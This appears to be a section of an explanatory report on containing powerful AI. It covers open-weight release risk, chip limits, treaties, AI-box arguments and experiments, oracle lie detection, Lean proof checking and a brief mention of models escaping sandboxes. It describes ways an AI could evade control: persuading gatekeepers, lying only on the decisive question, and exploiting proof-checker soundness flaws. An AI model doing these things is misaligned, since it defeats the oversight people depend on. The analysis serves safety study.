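| One never frees its system, the rest have a 10% chance | 34% | 61% |
| Each has a 5% chance | 23% | 40% |

If one company out of ten is perfectly careful, the risk falls by only four percentage points, whereas it falls by 25 points if all ten are somewhat more careful.

However, the formula treats all developers as equally advanced. If one company is five months ahead, nobody else can free a comparable system until they catch up, so its restraint delays the danger by about five months. A company in tenth place delays nothing by holding back if the nine ahead of it publish anyway.

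The formula also assumes that developers act independently, but they copy one another, for example through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) describes a dispute over whether Chinese open models owe their progress to distillation. After American companies strengthened their defences against it, Chinese developers went about two months without a notable release, and critics took this as proof that they depended on it. Kimi K3.1 Pro arrived despite the defences, and Moonshot attributes the gains of the previous version, K3, to its own new designs. This is decent evidence that Chinese developers do not depend entirely on copying, but it does not show how much copying helps. To the extent that copying helps, a company that keeps a model from the public also slows its followers, so its restraint gains more time than the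 length of its current lead.

Developers also copy each other's decisions. If all ten did whatever the leader did, the chance of a release would be the leader's own 10%, and adding more developers wouldn't raise it. OpenAI restricted the strongest hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra five months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, which suggests that restraint can spread. Releases can spread too, if rivals conclude that there is no longer any point in waiting.

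Rules can bind several developers at once. Suppose an agreement covers six of the ten and cuts their yearly chance to 1% each, while four stay outside it at 10%. The overall chance is then:

1 − (0.99^6 × 0.9^4) ≈ 38%

This is much lower than 65%, but the four outsiders alone would produce a 34% chance, so a stricter rule for the six would hardly help.

Finally, some releases are more dangerous than others. If only one freed system in ten did irreparable harm, the yearly chance of such harm with ten developers would be just under 10%.

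### What five months bought

The chance that somebody would release the kind of hacking ability that Anthropic withheld in April no longer needs estimating, because Zhipu had published GLM-5.3 by September. Fasano and colleagues judge that, like Mythos Preview, it can build complete attacks without human help. Counting back six to seven months from Lee and Barry's measurement gives a date between mid-March and mid-April, which is consistent with that judgement.

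Anthropic's partners used those five months to look for flaws that attackers could otherwise have found first. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare. They can use it to repair software, improve their monitoring and practise responding to attacks. Governments can use it to negotiate, which usually takes longer.

Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argued in June that open models had advanced so far that it no longer mattered whether Mythos was restricted. This is right if the aim was to keep the ability from attackers permanently, but a restriction meant to let defenders go first only had to last until they had done most of their work.

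Finding a flaw early protects users only once they have installed the repair. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on six Firefox releases from repairs that the browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Each attack cost about $1,000. A published repair can therefore help attackers until users receive it, and if defenders lose their lead before then, users are still exposed to the flaws defenders found.

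This kind of lead also restarts with each new ability and lasts about as long each time. If society needs two years to adapt to an ability, a five-month lead is too short, even if developers reliably provide one.

A lead of a few months helps less if the danger is a misaligned system, because engineers can patch a browser but nobody has a comparable repair for an AI with bad aims. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the UK institute told the government in November that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. Researchers can use the lead to look for better methods, but they may not find any in time.

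### The case for publishing weights

AISI lists several advantages of open weights. A hospital or bank can run a model without sending data to the developer. Users can adapt the model to their own work, and no company can change or withdraw it once they depend on it. Some safety research needs the weights themselves. Open models are also cheaper, for attackers as well as legitimate users. One long hacking test cost AISI about $85 with the comparable Claude models and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

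Defenders benefit from open-weight models too, as Hugging Face did when it used a Chinese one to analyse the July attack. Publishing weights also addresses the worry that boxing would let a few companies decide who may use the most powerful systems.

The writer Nathan Lambert went further this autumn, arguing that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview's weights in April. Although GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month, he saw little public evidence of new harm. On this view, an open model speeds up an existing risk rather than creating a new kind.

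But GLM-5.3 came out after defenders had spent five months using Mythos Preview to look for flaws, so the calm that followed may be partly a result of the restriction. The calm doesn't show what would have happened in April, before anyone had done that work.

Lambert soon became less confident. In October, developers disclosed a wave of critical flaws in widely used software, and some people began calling the month "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the earlier argument but admits to being nervous about it, and accepts that "fine" understates the disruption for anyone who had not expected a turbulent period. Lambert still thinks people will muddle through, and notes that finding a flaw is only one step in a successful attack.

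So far the evidence mostly supports Lambert on the scale of the harm, since no known disaster has followed the release of GLM-5.3. It justifies much less confidence about later models. A company that finds it underestimated a model's danger can stop selling access to it, but cannot recall weights it has already published.

### Limits on chips

Governments could try to keep n in the formula small by restricting chip sales. Training a leading model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, and few companies can make the best ones. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, though it has changed the rules several times.

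Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Having less computing power may well have slowed Chinese developers, who might otherwise have caught up completely, but their best open model is only three months behind on Raschka's measure.

Chip limits also hinder training a new model much more than running an existing one. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year. Limits on sales to China also don't stop American companies from publishing weights, as Amazon did with Ergo on December 1.

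### The Manchester Compact and other agreements

An international agreement could set conditions for publishing the weights of the most dangerous models. It could start with just China and the United States. If both governments enforced it, it would cover the leading open models of 2026, which come from Chinese and American companies (Moonshot, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Amazon).

The two countries have agreed on AI policy once this year, but on a different subject. In September, every member of the G20, a group of major economies, backed an American framework that favours existing regulators over new ones for AI. Large differences over safety and oversight remain, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). The resulting text, the G20's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), is mainly about growth and productivity, and its objectives are voluntary.

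Distrust is a further obstacle. In the same week, a social media account with links to Chinese state television accused the United States of using safety limits to assert control over the technology, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). American companies gain commercially if fewer free models compete with theirs, so the suspicion has some basis even if the danger is real.

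Britain wants to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four aims: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check developers' work, and AI should serve the public good and be kept from bad actors. The UK institute is due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

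The compact is still only a proposal, which Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on November 30. The announcement does not mention open weights, but its first aim would be very hard to reconcile with them. A developer cannot step in once thousands of people have their own copies of a model, so a strict version of the compact would rule out publishing the most powerful models. China, whose companies lead in open models, would have reason to object.

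A delay might be easier to agree on than a ban. According to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), Moonshot began selling access to the model on October 23 and promised the weights by November 4. During those 12 days, Moonshot could still have withdrawn the model. An agreement could lengthen this period to a few months and require independent tests before the weights are released. But the United States and China would both have to accept it. If only American companies waited, the gap on Raschka's measure would still be three months, because the model that sets it is Chinese.

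## Machine-checked proofs: using a system's results without letting it out

Keeping a system boxed would be easier if developers could still get valuable work out of it. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone could do this with a superintelligence, because any channel that lets useful results out also lets out the AI's influence. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, they accept that developers could easily build a secure box by burying the computers under a dozen metres of concrete and letting nobody near them, though the AI inside would be "safe, but useless".

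### Alice and her instructions

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that is allowed to talk to only one person, Alice. Her employers hope that the AI will invent miraculous technology through her. But if no human could have invented it, Alice will have to do many things she doesn't understand, such as building parts whose purpose she can't work out. By following the AI's instructions, she effectively acts as its arms and legs, so it doesn't need to persuade her to open the box.

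The philosopher David Chalmers similarly argued in 2010 that a perfectly leakproof system is impossible, or at least pointless, because an AI must affect people to be useful to them, and even watching it lets information out. He still favoured testing early systems in a leaky box.

The argument runs as follows:

1. A boxed AI is useful only if its output changes what people do.
2. An AI with bad aims can choose output that leads people to do harm.
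3. When the output is beyond human understanding, people can't tell whether it is harmful.
4. So nobody can safely use a boxed AI for superhuman work.

The argument is weakest in claiming that people can't judge work they don't understand, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Few people could quickly find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 × 97 works. How far the argument undermines boxing depends on how much valuable work is also easier to check than to produce.

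### What the AI-box experiment tested

Yudkowsky designed the AI-box experiment, in which one person plays the boxed machine and another plays its gatekeeper, to answer people who said that no machine could ever persuade them to let it out. The two players type to each other in private for at least two hours. The gatekeeper can refuse everything, for any reason or none, but has to keep talking. The AI player can't offer real bribes or make real threats, and wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily lets the AI out.

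Yudkowsky won two games in 2002, with $10 and $20 at stake, and then one of three later games for higher stakes. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, another player, Tuxedage, reported two wins after an earlier loss. Tuxedage then lost two more games, one of which ran to about 13,000 words.

A single win is enough to show that a gatekeeper who felt certain of refusing was wrong, but the results reveal little about how often persuasion would work. Yudkowsky's five games were not a random sample, because people volunteered to play and he chose whom to accept. Even if they had been, three wins would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

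The players also agree never to reveal what they said. Yudkowsky's reason is that anyone who read a winning argument would insist it wouldn't have worked on them. That is fair, but the secrecy means outsiders can't tell whether the argument would have worked on someone guarding a real AI. A gatekeeper might have given in because only $20 was at stake, or to draw attention to the danger. Real gatekeepers would have far more reason to refuse, though a superintelligence would presumably be far more persuasive than Yudkowsky. He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

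The experiment doesn't test Alice's problem. Under Yudkowsky's rules, the AI player doesn't win if the gatekeeper accepts a complicated blueprint, even one that a real AI could obviously use to get loose. Someone who would never agree to open the box might still build whatever the AI designed.

### Oracles and the lie that matters

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* is a shorter companion to *Thinking inside the box*, the 2012 review of ways to control an oracle. It gives one reason to prefer an oracle to an AI that acts on its own. People with opposing values would disagree about what an independent AI should do, but they could all agree that an oracle should stay in its box and answer accurately.

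The companion paper suggests limiting the oracle to three answers: "yes", "no" and "undetermined". Each answer then carries at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits. At eight bits per character, the oracle would need about 5,000 answers to spell out a 1,000-character message. Its keepers could also reset it after each run, which would make long-term plans harder.

But a one-word answer can still be a dangerous lie, for example if the question is whether a drug is safe. The paper therefore suggests asking only questions that people could answer themselves, given enough time, and then checking a random thousand of the answers. If a fraction f of the answers is false, the chance of catching at least one is:

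1 − (1 − f)^1000

The keepers will almost certainly notice if one answer in a hundred is false. The chance that they notice falls to 63% if one in a thousand is false, and to 0.1% if one in a million is. Random checks therefore work well against an oracle that lies often, but not against one that lies only on the most important question.

The paper calls its review of control methods "a generally discouraging exercise". It concludes that an oracle is safer than an AI free to act, but still not safe, because people could fall for its tricks or come to depend on it. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) likewise reports general agreement that confinement is at best a temporary measure. He points out that programmers can completely verify a simple tic-tac-toe program but not a frontier model.

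The people containing an AI system can sometimes check its work instead of the system itself. In mathematics, they can check every answer, including those they could never have found themselves.

### How to check a proof without trusting its author

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem asks whether a fluid that starts out smooth can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. The system proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on it.

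According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, writing about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 100 billion words. A gatekeeper reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need more than 700 years to read them all.

Nobody has to read them to know that the proof is correct. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language for computer-checkable proofs, and verifying it. OpenAI put the Lean version in a public repository, as The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reported, so others can run the check.

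The check works like this:

1. People settle on a statement of the theorem in Lean, without any proof.
2. The AI supplies a proof, which can be as long and strange as it likes.
3. Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, tests every step against fixed rules of logic. A single bad step sinks the proof.
4. Comparator, a tool for checking proofs from untrusted authors, confirms that the AI proved the agreed statement and used only permitted axioms (basic assumptions). Lean normally needs just three.
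5. A second checker, which other programmers wrote independently, can repeat the test.

If an AI that wants to deceive everyone leaves a gap in its reasoning, the kernel rejects the proof. If it proves an easier theorem or adds an extra assumption, Comparator rejects the proof. The outcome therefore doesn't depend on the AI's motives or OpenAI's honesty.

People still have to check the statement of the theorem. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* notes that humans must confirm that the Lean version says what mathematicians meant. If its definition of the outside force accidentally allowed an infinite force, for example, an AI could make the fluid blow up just by applying one. But a statement is much shorter than its proof, and the Clay Institute published the official wording in 2000, so OpenAI couldn't change the problem to suit its proof.

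The checker itself can also have flaws. The official guide to Lean distinguishes honest authors, who may make mistakes, from malicious ones, who try to mislead. A boxed AI should count as possibly malicious. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two flaws that would have let a malicious author pass off a false theorem as proved. Patrick Hulin found one with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, but that flaw didn't affect Comparator, according to the release notes for Lean (2026).

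The other flaw was more serious because it worked even through Comparator. The independent checker nanoda did not have it, but Lean's release notes say that Ramana Kumar, who discovered the flaw, showed how one proof could exploit both it and a separate flaw in nanoda. Lean's developers had a repair ready an hour after they received the report, according to *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*. OpenAI's proof came out six weeks later and uses a newer version of Lean.

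A capable AI could therefore look for a flaw in the checker instead of a way out of its box. A Lean file can also run other code while a computer processes it, so the keepers should open it in a separate sandbox. This brings back the problem of escape, but in a much easier form, because the kernel is small enough for experts to examine, other programmers can write their own versions of it, and the machine that runs it needs to report only "yes" or "no".

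A Lean check doesn't show who deserves credit for a proof. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had already used AI to solve a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Buckmaster suggested that OpenAI had benefited from their work. OpenAI denies having seen it, but cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models. Buckmaster and Alpöge's Euler proof also passed a Lean check, according to Scientific American, so the dispute over credit doesn't cast doubt on either result.

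### Were the agents in a box?

By OpenAI's account, the agents were partly contained. They could run code, send messages within their own group and read a cached copy of the internet, which suggests that they had no live connection. OpenAI writes that it used the same "monitoring and isolation" as in all its frontier evaluations, but gives no further details. This assurance deserves some caution because the sandbox in the Hugging Face incident had failed less than two months earlier.

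The system was also not an oracle in the strict sense, because its output influenced people long before anyone had checked a finished proof. OpenAI's researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to carry useful ideas from one group of agents to another. When about 100 agents solved a version of the Euler problem, the researchers moved other agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution.

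Agents in a stricter box could have proved the same theorem, perhaps more slowly. They would have worked with a library of mathematics and no outside contact, and a checker would have reported whether they had succeeded. An AI with bad aims could still refuse to prove a true statement, but it couldn't pass off a false one as proved unless it found a flaw in the checker.

However, mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true. To learn that, they have to read the proof or have someone explain it, which opens a wider channel. The proof may also be hard to read. Buckmaster described the first AI-generated proof that Alpöge sent him as "the most horrendous I have ever read". Still, a discussion of fluid flow gives an AI much less opportunity to do harm than instructions for building a machine. Blow-up also has no immediate practical consequences, as Quanta Magazine explains, because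 real fluids consist of molecules.

### An enzyme and a code

Biological results are much harder to check. In September, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the basis of a widely used gene-editing method. As of early October, nobody knew what the new enzymes did, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026).

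Biologists can quickly confirm that the genetic sequence is in the databases, but they need laboratory experiments to learn its function. Like Alice, they would be making something at an AI's suggestion before they know what it does. The risk seems small in this case because the agents found a natural system rather than designing one. It would be greater with an enzyme that had never existed, especially if an AI had also written the laboratory instructions.

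In cryptography, a result can be correct and easy to confirm but still dangerous. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They had told the US government first and saw no immediate threat to the public. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

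Even a perfect proof checker would not make these results safer. Whoever runs the model has to contain the methods it discovers as well as the model itself, because a thief who stole the methods wouldn't need the model.

The companies could still use what they had found. They moved up their own switch to newer encryption standards, which the weaknesses don't affect, to the first half of 2027. Others can do the same without knowing the methods, so in this case a very short message ("switch sooner") carries much of the benefit and little of the danger. The message wasn't entirely harmless, since Bitcoin's price fell sharply, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026).

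Whether a boxed system can safely do a job therefore depends on how hard it is to check whether the result is right and whether the result could do harm.

| Kind of work | Is the result right? | Could it do harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem in pure mathematics | A computer can check the proof | Seldom, and experts can usually tell from the statement |
| Software | Tests help, and a proof can show that it meets its specification | It may do something that the specification forgot to forbid |
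| Weakness in encryption | Experts can often confirm it quickly | Yes, if the method spreads |
| New enzyme or drug | Only experiments can tell, sometimes after years | The experiments may themselves be risky |
| Business or political strategy | People may learn only after following it | Much of the harm may appear too late to undo |

Boxing works best for pure mathematics, where both checks are easy, and worst for business strategy, where nobody can properly test the advice without acting on it. The argument from Alice is right about that kind of work and about machines too advanced for anyone to test, but it doesn't hold for everything a boxed AI might do.

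### Tools, agents and who would pay

Even if a boxed system can do some useful work, an unboxed one may do much more. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* compares tool AIs, which only give people information, with agent AIs, which act for themselves. He expects agents to outcompete tools, arguing that they are more valuable to users and that the freedom to act makes them more intelligent.

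The economic reason is that people are slow. If human checks take up a share h of the time a task needs, then even an infinitely fast AI can speed the task up by a factor of only:

1 / h

If checking takes half the time, the work can go at most twice as fast. People can also make the results worse. Gwern writes that in chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, human mistakes were increasingly deciding games by about 2007, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

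This objection is strong where a person has to approve each action, as in high-speed trading. It is much weaker in mathematics, where a program checks the proofs. It is also weaker in medicine, where an agent would have to wait for clinical trials just as an oracle would. If trials take eight of the ten years needed to develop a drug, an AI that did everything else instantly would make development only 25% faster, whether or not it was in a box.

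Gwern's other reason is that an agent can choose which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to think about a problem. But it can do much of this inside a box. OpenAI's AI mathematicians were agents by any reasonable definition, since they ran programs, divided into groups and sent one another 2.7 million messages while solving Navier–Stokes. People outside the box could still treat the whole group as an oracle that returned a proof. The arrangement would work less well for an AI that had to learn from customers or run a factory. The box must also hold thousands of agents with the skills and persistence that let other models escape their sandboxes in July.

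A system that only gives advice may not stay that way. *Tools want to become agents* points out that for almost any goal, the best plan an AI can offer may be to use the AI as an agent, because it is one of its owner's most powerful resources. Asking for a proof of a fixed statement avoids this problem, because no recommendation can count as a correct answer.

But pure mathematics won't pay for a frontier model. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated that the computing for Navier–Stokes cost several million dollars. The prize is $1 million, and the company doesn't intend to claim it. The six prizes still open last summer total $6 million, which is about an hour of OpenAI's revenue.

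Checkable work would have to spread to industry to cover its costs. Software is the best candidate, since a customer could demand a program together with a proof that it meets its specification. Until very recently, such proofs were "excruciatingly tedious" to produce (Cook, 2026, *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*). AI has changed this. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 1.2 million lines of Lean in three weeks on one project, while people took nine years to write the 2.3 million lines of Lean's main mathematics library. But somebody still has to write the specification. A program proven to sort a list correctly could also send a copy of the list to a stranger, unless the specification forbids this.

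But most customers want agents connected to their own files and accounts, and *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives this demand as a reason developers make their models more agentic. Suppose a boxed system would earn its owner $1 billion a year from checkable work, or $5 billion if released. An owner who cared only about money would keep it boxed only if the expected cost of releasing it exceeded $4 billion a year. If a disaster would cost the owner $100 billion, its yearly chance would have to be above 4%. An owner who expected other people to bear most of the damage would accept a much higher risk.

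These invented figures assume that the boxed system must earn as much as it would if released. A large developer can instead sell weaker models and keep its strongest one for work that people can check. OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra when it solved Navier–Stokes with a much more capable model that it had not released. Revenue from other products can therefore fund a boxed system, at least until a rival starts selling an equally capable one. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters could slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expects that "the pressure will always be there".
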